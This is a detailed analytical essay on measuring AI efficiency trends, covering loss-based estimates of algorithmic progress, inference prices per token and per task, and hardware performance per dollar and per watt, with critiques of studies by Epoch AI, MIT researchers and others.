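Before 2026, an index rising 14 points a year might have gained 11 of them from better use of tokens and 3 from better pretraining. If those shares reversed in 2026, loss would fall much faster while the index kept rising 14 points a year. This hypothesis comes from a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It also requires a coincidence, because gains from token use must have slowed by about as much as gains from pretraining sped up.

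Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four metrics around the arrival of reasoning models. The one metric that didn't accelerate came from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This is some evidence that much of the gain on the other metrics came from models using more inference, although Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on this kind of task.

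Another possibility is that loss and capability aren't linearly related, so a break in one need not produce a break in the other. Du (2024) found that pretraining loss predicts performance on many tasks regardless of model size, but that on some tasks models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold. Average performance over many tasks with different thresholds could rise steadily or in bursts as loss falls.

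Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measures how much capability improves when loss stays the same, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov calculated each base model's loss on text written after its training, corrected for the tokenizer, and fitted a formula that predicts the Epoch Capabilities Index score from the loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that pace (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) was possible without any improvement in pretraining loss.

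The result was much the same on web text, code and a third mix, which weakens Ord's objection to testing on code, at least for these models. But the sample has only 19 models. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so a regression struggles to separate the effect of the date from the effect of the loss, as it did with the older records of training compute. Another limitation is that the 52% comes from dividing a trend across all the models by a trend among the best ones. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for the leading companies' private models.

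### From a loss curve to an efficiency rate

To turn the published losses into a rate per training FLOP, one needs to know how much extra compute would have lowered the loss by the same amount without better methods. Write the loss as a function of effective compute:

L = E + K × (a × C)^(−γ)

C is the physical training compute, and a is the algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference model. E is the irreducible loss, K is a constant, and γ sets how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. For an older and a newer model on the same test text, this gives:

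growth in effective compute = ((L_old − E) ÷ (L_new − E))^(1/γ)

growth in efficiency = growth in effective compute ÷ growth in physical compute

L_old and L_new are public for OpenAI's models, but E, γ and the compute are not. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki names the unknown floor of the loss as one of the difficulties with using it. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761, but the growth in effective compute this implies depends heavily on the missing constants. The table uses an invented floor of 0.4 and gives that growth for two values of γ, one close to Ho and colleagues' fit to past models and one from the MIT experiments with small transformers. Neither value of γ comes from OpenAI's code.

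| Irreducible loss E | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.093 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31× | 6× |
| 0.4 | 790× | 36× |

If the newer run used ten times as much compute, its efficiency would be between 0.6 and 79 times that of the older run. The published losses are therefore consistent with either worse methods or very rapid progress.

OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing the pretraining FLOP of each model and the losses of several models that it trained with one recipe at different budgets. Those losses would determine E and γ for its test text. If the gain from new methods grows with scale, OpenAI would need to publish such losses for both an old and a new recipe, because their exponents would differ. Anthropic has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, but a shared upper limit doesn't show how compute grew from one model to the next. *Measurements for understanding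 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, includes a breakdown of the company's total compute, but this wouldn't show that growth either unless it identified individual runs.

Comparing the two companies would also require losses on a common test text, measured per character or byte instead of per token. Calculating a rate based on capability instead of loss would require knowing the compute used for reinforcement learning and the number of tokens each model used to get its score. Without the token counts, readers can't tell how much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o comes from better training and how much from using more compute at inference.

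## Prices and token counts: capability per inference token and per dollar

Sellers publish their prices, and anyone who runs a benchmark can count the tokens a model uses, so inference is much better documented than training. But published rates of improvement range from none to 900-fold a year, partly because studies use "the price of AI" for different measurements.

The price per token is what a seller charges for text that goes into or comes out of a model, usually quoted per million tokens. A buyer pays the price per task, which combines that price with the tokens per task, at separate rates for the prompt and the answer:

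price per task = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, o4-mini (April 2025) on a high reasoning setting and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on a low one. Each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 generated far fewer tokens at a higher price per token, and its total cost was about a third of o4-mini's. The change in price per token in the table is calculated from the other two figures.

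| Quantity | Change over eight months | Same pace over a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output tokens (43 million to 5 million) | 8.6× fewer | 25× fewer |
| Price per output token | about 2.9× higher | about 5× higher |
| Cost of the whole test | about 3× lower | about 5× lower |

Someone who looked only at the price per token would conclude that solving these problems had become more expensive.

When buyers move from ordinary models to reasoning models, the cost of a task can rise even if the price per token falls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it, and Anthropic charged the same price per token either way. Even if Anthropic had halved that price at the same time, the bill for a task would have risen five- to tenfold. *The Price of Progress* gives a hypothetical example in which the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly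 better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the new best score costs ten times as much as the old one.

### Tokens alone

The FrontierMath comparison is the clearest published case of two models reaching the same score with very different token counts, but 25-fold a year is a poor estimate of any trend because it annualizes a single eight-month gap between two models on different reasoning settings. GPT-5.2's higher price also suggests that each of its tokens requires more compute, in which case OpenAI reduced the token count partly by using more compute per token.

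Epoch AI describes two ways token counts fall. Developers can train a model to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Models can also now do more reasoning in a single step, so a problem that once took a long chain of written reasoning may need only a short one. The second change might require larger models, which would raise the cost of each token.

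In other pairs, capability per token fell. The newer of Alibaba's two Qwen models, for example, used about seven times as many tokens to get a better score. Capability per token usually falls between a model from before reasoning training and one from after it, but it can rise quickly between an early reasoning model and a later one. A yearly rate of progress per token therefore depends mostly on which years it covers.

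### Price per token at a fixed score

The most widely quoted price figures come from a 2025 study by Epoch AI, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. It uses six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond for science, MMLU for general knowledge, two sets of mathematics problems, HumanEval for programming, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better.

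Each time a model set a new record on a benchmark, Epoch AI took its score as a threshold. It then went through later models in order of release and kept those that reached the threshold at a lower price than any model before them. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time, using at least four data points, and calculated the yearly fall in price from the slope. Each price was an average that weighted input tokens three times as heavily as output tokens. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because their high token counts would make a comparison of token prices misleading.

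Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. The study's price list shows how much these rates depend on the period covered. The yearly figures below come from the study's fitted lines.

| Score to match | Period | Price per million tokens | Data points | Yearly fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
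| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU | March 2023 to October 2024 | $2.00 to $0.07 | 6 | about 9× |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | March 2023 to December 2024 | $37.50 to $0.12 | 6 | about 40× |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | May to December 2024 | $7.50 to $0.12 | 4 | about 900× |

The steepest line covers four models and seven months. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in September, the price fell 3.4-fold, or roughly 29-fold a year. Then Microsoft released Phi 4, a small model that matched GPT-4o on these questions at an eighteenth of Gemini 1.5 Pro's price. The fitted line falls about 53-fold in seven months, which extrapolates to 900-fold a year. Without Phi 4, the line would continue to DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both released within the next two months, and the fall would be about 150-fold a year. How meaningful the 900-fold rate is therefore depends largely on whether Phi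 4 is as capable as GPT-4o at anything besides this test.

When Epoch AI dropped all data from before January 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Rates also rose for scores that models had reached earlier, which Epoch AI took as evidence that price falls had accelerated. That may be right, but one very cheap model at the end of a short record also has a large effect on the slope.

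Epoch AI compared six of this study's trends with the actual cost of running the tests, which also depends on token counts. The largest difference was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of the test fell 200-fold. Leaving out reasoning models was a bigger limitation than ignoring token counts. In its 2026 article, Epoch AI calls the study less than ideal evidence for this reason, and because developers may have tuned models for the tests or trained them on the questions. The article instead estimates that the cost of a given capability falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year.

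### The price of running a whole benchmark

*The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach's group at MIT, estimates a similar rate from much denser data. The group collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. It took the lowest price any seller offered and multiplied it by the number of tokens Epoch AI had recorded when running each model on a benchmark. This gives the price of one complete run, including any reasoning tokens.

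The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems called OTIS Mock AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs. A model whose price changed appears more than once, so GPQA Diamond has 138 data points from 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 from 19.

For each benchmark, the group fitted the following regression:

ln(price of a run) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t

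Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 50% to 68%. β1 measures how much the price rises with the score, and β2 measures how the price of the same score changes over time. That price falls by a factor of e^(−β2) each year, so a β2 of −1.67 means a 5.3-fold yearly fall.

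For its main estimates, the group left out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, reasoning that sensible buyers would not choose it. It then repeated the fit with all models, and again with only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table shows the yearly falls, with 90% intervals for the main estimates.

| Benchmark | Best value, all models | Best value, open-weight only | Every model | Every open-weight model |
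| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.8× | 1.2× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 7.0× | 2.7× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32) | too few models | 1.6× | too few models |

The headline rate of 5 to 10 times a year summarises the first column. The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes a rise in price because only 13 data points remain after the restriction.

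Gundlach's group gives three reasons why these rates are so far below Epoch AI's median of 50. It counted tokens as well as token prices, its data start about a year later, and it had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The later start is a doubtful explanation because Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024. Counting tokens matters mainly because the group's data include reasoning models. Among the models Epoch AI checked, the difference was at most twofold. The method probably matters too. The group's regression across all scores averages slow and fast cases, while Epoch AI fits a separate line for each threshold, so a few extreme thresholds set the top of its range.

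### From falling prices to better algorithms

To separate better methods from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, *The Price of Progress* makes two adjustments. It uses open-weight models only, because many companies can sell the same downloadable model and competition should keep its price close to cost. It then divides by the yearly improvement in hardware. The whole decomposition multiplies out as follows:

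| Part of the yearly price fall | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total, all best-value models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Attributed to competition | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Attributed to hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Left for algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The estimate of about threefold a year comes from the last row. It is less certain than the close agreement between the two benchmarks suggests, because the competition estimates differ so much. A company that cuts its profit margin lowers its price per token by the same proportion whether the customer asks about chemistry or mathematics. A competition effect of 15% a year on one test and 150% on the other therefore suggests that something else separates the two groups of models. Perhaps private models improved at mathematics faster than open-weight models did. That would be algorithmic progress, which the adjustment would have removed by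 mistake.

There is little evidence on profit margins. Epoch AI's 2025 study looked for signs that shrinking profits explained the price falls and found no clear evidence. Yet Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* presents the same price falls as a sign of both a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency.

Prices of open-weight models can also be far out of proportion to the computation the models use. Of the two Qwen models, both open-weight, the newer uses about 3 billion active parameters per token and the older 72 billion, so the newer does less than a twentieth of the arithmetic per token. But the cost of running the index, divided by the tokens generated, was about $0.63 per million tokens for the newer model and $0.40 for the older one. The cheapest seller may have charged less than the prices behind these figures, which is why Gundlach's group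 used the lowest price available. Still, a study based on these figures would have recorded a price rise even though the arithmetic per token fell sharply.

The hardware adjustment contains a small error. The group cites a finding that chips' performance per dollar improves about 30% a year, but treats this as a 30% fall in cost and divides by 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7). A 30% gain in performance per dollar lowers the cost of an operation by 23%, so the divisor should be 1.3. The correction raises the algorithmic estimates to 3.5 and 3.6, a minor change given 90% intervals of roughly 1.4 to 8.

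Restricting the sample to the best-value models matters much more. With every open-weight model included, the hardware-adjusted rate is 1.9 a year on Mock AIME. On GPQA Diamond it is 0.85, a slight decline in efficiency, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7. The group attributes this to many developers aiming for speed or for skills the benchmark doesn't test. That's plausible, but the threefold rate then describes the best models available for one kind of task, and efficiency improved much more slowly for the average new open-weight model.

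To support its threefold rate, the group also cites an energy study that found a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held constant. But that gain accumulated between 2023 and 2025, so it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided the hardware adjustment by using mid-2025 prices for both old and new open-weight models, so every model was running on current chips. They sorted the models into bands by score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tracked the lowest price in each band. These prices fell 7- to 28-fold a year, with a geometric mean of 11.8. A regression on a wider set of models gave a fall of only 3- to 4-fold a year. Both estimates use prices per token, so they leave out the growth in tokens per task.

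Gundlach and colleagues also found that input tokens were getting cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens. An average price that weights input three times as heavily as output therefore overstates how quickly long reasoning, which is all output, is getting cheaper.

### How long a level of capability has been available

Gundlach's group also split the models into bands by score and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each band. On GPQA Diamond, that price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The group suggests that developers may rely more on distillation and mixtures of experts at the high end. In the band from 40% to 60%, the price dropped suddenly when all models were included but not when only open-weight models were, so the drop seems to reflect competition.

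A simpler possibility is that the highest scores are also the ones that models reached most recently. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Just after a model first reached a score, the cost per question was falling 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it was falling 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Averaged over scores of all ages, the rate was 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until rivals and better technology bring the price down.

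Any single yearly rate is therefore misleading for predicting the price of a particular capability. If the quarterly rate slows steadily between those two values, a new capability becomes about 350 times cheaper in two years. Extending the initial rate over the same period would make it 5,600 times cheaper. The 900-fold figure from 2025 covers the first seven months after GPT-4o reached its score, when the price would be falling fastest.

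The same pattern helps explain the often-repeated result that the cost of AI halves every two months, or falls about 64-fold a year. The result comes from the 19 programming tasks of WeirdML. The calculation sets the cost of each score to 1 on the day a model first reached it, then fits one curve to how all these costs fell afterwards. Because every score is tracked from that first day, the early drops count heavily.

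Matching GPT-4's score on WeirdML cost about $0.60 a task with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and $0.0014 with Llama 3.3 70B by the summer of 2025. That is a fall of about 430-fold in two years, or 21-fold a year, a third of the fitted rate. Some of the older prices, mostly for open-weight models, are also unreliable because the calculation uses 2025 prices for models that sellers had offered earlier at other prices.

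Aider Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 programming exercises in six languages, gave a similar result from about one year of data. The estimate depended heavily on the regression method. The halving time was 2.4 months when all of the error was attributed to price and 1.0 month when it was all attributed to time. These are annual reductions of about 31-fold and more than 3,000-fold, and the choice between the two methods is largely a matter of convention. On WeirdML, the same methods gave 2.4 and 1.7 months.

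A 2025 study by Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues instead uses "cost-of-pass", the expected cost of getting one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. A model that costs 2 cents a try and succeeds 10% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 20 cents, while one that costs 10 cents a try and succeeds 80% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 12.5 cents. *The Price of Progress* reports that cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, and 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024.

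Cost-of-pass does not require models to reach a fixed score, so an unreliable model can rank first if it is cheap enough. This makes sense for jobs where someone can recognise a correct answer at almost no cost. When checking is expensive, as it often is in software or law, cost-of-pass leaves out much of what the user pays. It also probably makes progress look faster on easy tests, because small models can solve those problems in a try or two, while AIME problems still needed long and costly reasoning in this period.

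### The rising cost of the best models

While the price of reaching a given score falls, the best available score keeps getting more expensive to reach. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year across its three benchmarks. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI spent around $3,000 per task running o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

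Some of the apparent progress in scores therefore reflects extra spending. Gundlach's group regressed the logit score on date, then added the price of the run as a second variable. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models gained 1.30 logits a year before controlling for price and 0.68 after. A model that started at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the faster rate, but 66% if spending stayed constant. Roughly half of the progress on this test is associated with higher spending. On Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, holding the price constant lowered the rate by only 15% to 20%.

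Gundlach's group suggests that the difference may arise because reinforcement learning greatly improved models' mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of running them. According to Epoch AI's summary, Toby Ord argues instead that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for more tokens to get the benefit.

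Ord's estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published for o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would have to increase about 10,000-fold to match the whole gain from inference. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, because the charts have few data points and no numbers on their horizontal axes. Better training methods can also change the slope, and in one experiment at much smaller scale, a change of method more than doubled it.

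Ord also stresses that the cost of inference, unlike that of training, recurs with every use. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability soon falls. If an AI first manages a demanding job for $50,000 and the cost then drops tenfold a year, the same job costs $500 two years later. But Epoch AI expects limits to this, since a model below some minimum size probably can't act as a capable general agent, however well it is distilled. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so benchmarks may overstate how far prices have fallen.

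Spending per task can rise without efficiency falling, because tasks have been getting longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates paying for more attempts or longer reasoning on the same task from paying for a larger task. Within the range of task sizes a model handles well, its cost grows roughly in proportion to the size of the task and stays a constant fraction of what a person would charge. Beyond that range, each further gain takes more and more compute. The rising cost on GPQA Diamond is of the first kind, because the questions stayed the same. On tests of AI agents that include longer and longer projects, rising costs could mean that the agents are doing more work.

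### Prices in 2026

Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought*, the full report behind the Epoch AI article, that the cost of a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023. This is the 13-fold yearly rate. It is highest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold, and lowest for games, at 7- to 10-fold. Roodman and Bye give the example of o3, which could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in early 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year. That is close to the rate they found for newly reached scores.

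Other reports from the second half of 2026 also describe falling prices. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by a company that makes software for neuroscience, uses Artificial Analysis's measured costs per task to estimate that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier, and that the decline is speeding up. By September, falling prices were worrying investors. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, presented cheaper tokens as a threat to the case for the industry's enormous spending.

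Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall across the wider market. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers with 4,605 benchmark scores, which were used to estimate each model's quality. Tracking the same model's price over time, as statistical agencies do for software, gave a fall of 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. This method misses most of the change because companies tend to lower prices by releasing a better or cheaper model and leaving the old one's price alone. Comparing models of equal quality gave a fall of 0.73 log points a year, which means the price roughly halved each year.

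Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. This seems to contradict the 13-fold rate, which also accounts for token counts. The most likely reason is that Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches each score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models a careful buyer would never pick. The same effect appears on a smaller scale in the MIT data, where open-weight prices on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year among the best-value models and 1.2-fold among all models. A forecast of what AI could cost should use the cheapest models, while an estimate of what businesses actually pay should cover the wider market, ideally weighted by how much of each model customers buy.

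Neither approach measures how much of the fall in price comes from lower costs for sellers. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so users may be paying less than the service costs to provide. Adding those losses back would probably flatten the price curve. It would matter most for the newest private models, because rival sellers don't run the same model in an open market.

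Benchmark contamination, where models have seen the test questions during training, is another source of error. When Zhu removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new versions, but the estimated yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the size of the main estimate. A stable ranking is therefore little evidence that a price trend calculated from the same scores is reliable. A ranking depends only on the order of the models, while a quality-adjusted price depends on the gaps between their scores. If a new model's true lead over an old one is half as large as it appeared, the adjustment gives it too much credit for quality and overstates how far the price has fallen. The same problem affects every regression that uses the size of score differences, including the one in *The Price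 of Progress*.

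## Hardware and energy measurements: operations per dollar and capability per watt

*The Price of Progress* corrected for better hardware using a trend of about 30% a year in operations per dollar. Epoch AI has since published a faster trend, and the choice between them changes the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Studies of energy need a similar correction for improvements in operations per joule.

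### Operations per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, puts the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 chips from companies including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them:

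performance per dollar = sum of (peak performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Peak performance here means operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. In constant 2025 dollars, peak performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Fitting an exponential trend to the twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Using only the first and last quarters gives about 40%, because growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

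Some changes in average performance per dollar have little to do with chip design. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and in late 2024 its sales pulled the average down by about 8%. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. This is part of the reason Google's TPU v6e appears almost six times as cost-effective as an H100. If spending moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, the average would rise even if neither company improved its chips.

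The older trend, also from Epoch AI, comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). It compares leading chips at release and includes the cost of the surrounding server by dividing the price of an eight-chip machine by eight. The newer series includes only the price of the chip's card or module.

These differences carry over to estimates of algorithmic progress. In the MIT data, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year among the best-value open-weight models. Dividing that by different hardware trends gives:

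| Hardware trend | Yearly hardware factor | Left for algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New purchases, 2023 to mid-2024 | 1.06× | 4.3× |
| Leading chips, 2024 estimate | 1.30× | 3.5× |
| New purchases, 2023 to 2025 | 1.49× | 3.1× |
| Purchases in 2025 compared with 2024 | 1.91× | 2.4× |

*The Price of Progress* mistook a 30% gain for a 30% price cut and so arrived at a factor of 1.43. The 49% trend gives almost the same result. The factor of 1.91 fits much of the study's period best but probably overstates the correction, because sellers run models on chips they bought over several years, and their whole stock improves later than their newest purchases.

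### 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit operations

A chip's speed depends on how many bits each number has, and newer chips have improved most at low precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts Epoch AI's data in 32-bit operations for every chip, which is consistent but leaves out the faster formats that AI developers use. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, with a similar trend in 32-bit. Special number formats and tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, added further gains. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second grew only about 20% a year, also excluding those gains.

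Comparing chips in different number formats exaggerates the gain between generations. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for Nvidia's Blackwell B200. The older H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the B200 looks nine times as fast. Measured in bit-operations, which multiply the number of operations by the bits in each format, it is only 2.3 times as fast.

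Comparing chips at different precisions also raises the measured gain per dollar. At 2025 prices, the GB200, another Blackwell chip, delivers 1.76 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the H100. Comparing the GB200's 4-bit operations per dollar with the H100's 16-bit operations per dollar gives a ratio of about seven.

The remaining factor of four comes from low precision, which is partly a hardware improvement and partly an algorithmic one. A hardware trend measured in bit-operations excludes this factor, so a study that divides a price fall by that trend counts the whole saving from low precision as algorithmic. A trend that follows each chip's fastest format counts the saving as hardware progress, which lowers the measured algorithmic rate. Either convention works if the study uses the same one for its software estimate.

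### Buying and renting

Epoch AI's trends use purchase prices, which leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, as Our World in Data points out for its own chart. A rental price covers those costs, the owner's profit and the hours when nobody rents the chip.

Rental and purchase prices give very different figures for operations per dollar. AIMultiple, a technology research site, lists a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour for an H100, so a dollar rents at most about 9 × 10^17 16-bit operations. A buyer who paid $26,000, Epoch AI's price for 2025, and ran the chip at full speed for four years would get about 5 × 10^18 operations per dollar, or five times as many, before paying for power and buildings. Rental prices also vary by seller. The median price for an H100 from one provider, Lium, is $1.79 an hour.

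Rental and purchase prices did not move together in 2026, so the choice between them affects a yearly rate. Tunguz, a technology investor, reports that the price of an hour on a B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to the Ornn Compute Price Index. Operations per rental dollar on the same chip therefore fell by more than half. Tunguz found that price jumps since September 2025 coincided with releases of major models. The releases plausibly caused the jumps, but this is only a correlation. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* likewise describes customers struggling to find clusters of chips to rent at all.

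The usual correction fails in a shortage like this. Suppose the price of reaching a given score halves in a year while the rental price of compute doubles. Dividing the twofold price drop by 1.49, to account for a 49% hardware gain, leaves a 1.3-fold improvement for algorithms. But if the seller pays the higher rent, its cost per task can halve only if each task uses a quarter as much compute, so the true improvement is fourfold. Most sellers fall somewhere in between, because they own chips or hold contracts of up to several years at older prices.

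### Operations per joule

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) measured the energy trend in 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, and Meta's MTIA chip reaches 2.1 × 10^12. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. Most of the figures come from manufacturers' datasheets, so the trend describes chips at peak speed.

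With these trends, a rate per FLOP converts directly into a rate per dollar or per joule, provided that utilization stays the same:

annual factor per dollar = annual factor per FLOP × growth in FLOP per dollar

annual factor per joule = annual factor per FLOP × growth in FLOP per joule

Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold yearly gain in pretraining becomes about 4.2-fold per dollar, using the 49% trend in operations per dollar, and 3.9-fold per joule. Anyone who treats either larger figure as a rate of algorithmic progress and then multiplies it by hardware improvement counts the hardware gains twice.

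Utilization is harder to hold constant for inference, where memory and the links between chips often limit speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarizes an index that accounts for both. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent inference as a year earlier. A study that corrects inference prices only for FLOP per dollar would attribute that gain to algorithms, although much of it may come from faster memory and better links.

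### Intelligence per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured capability and power together to see whether small models on personal computers could take over work from data centers. They tested more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters, on hardware ranging from an Apple desktop computer to Nvidia's B200 accelerator.

The roughly one million questions were half real chatbot requests and half reasoning problems, plus two smaller sets of exam questions. A model succeeded on an exam or reasoning question if its answer was correct. It succeeded on a chat request if another model judged its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model.

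Their main measure is the average success rate divided by the average power draw in watts. For each year they paired the best small model with the best local chip. The last column here follows from dividing the success rate by the published ratio:

| Year | Model | Chip | Success rate | Success rate per watt | Implied power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
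| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Capability per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a 3.1-fold gain to models and a 1.7-fold gain to chips. *The Price of Progress* cites the model gain, about 1.8-fold a year, in support of its threefold yearly rate.

The 3.1 is the 2025 success rate divided by the 2023 one, 71.3 ÷ 23.2. It isn't a saving of any resource, so it doesn't measure algorithmic progress. Better models can raise it by at most another factor of 1.4, because no model can succeed more than 100% of the time. It also varies with the questions. Between 2023 and 2025, success on chat requests rose from 29% to 98%, a factor of 3.4, while success on the hardest reasoning problems rose from 3.3% to 4.7%, a factor of 1.4.

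The chip factor, 1.7, is the ratio of the two power draws, 293 ÷ 171, and doesn't account for how much work each chip did per second. A slow chip that draws little power scores well on this measure even if it uses more energy per answer, and an iPhone drawing about 12 watts scores roughly seven times higher than workstation chips. The measure also mostly misses savings in arithmetic. Gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion active parameters per token, compared with about 12.9 billion for Mixtral, which shortens the time to answer but needn't lower the power draw.

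Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report success per joule, which accounts for the time taken. It rose 18-fold over the 16 months from April 2024 to August 2025, with models contributing a factor of about 3 and chips a factor of 5.9. The chip factor is far above the factor of about 1.6 that Epoch AI's trend gives over 16 months.

One likely reason is that the researchers ran one question at a time, so a chip spent most of its time waiting for memory, and newer chips have much faster memory. Running 64 questions at once instead of one on a B200 raised success per joule 11- to 20-fold. That is about as large as the 16-month gain, so a change in batch size between two studies could be mistaken for more than a year of progress.

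### Energy per Gemini prompt

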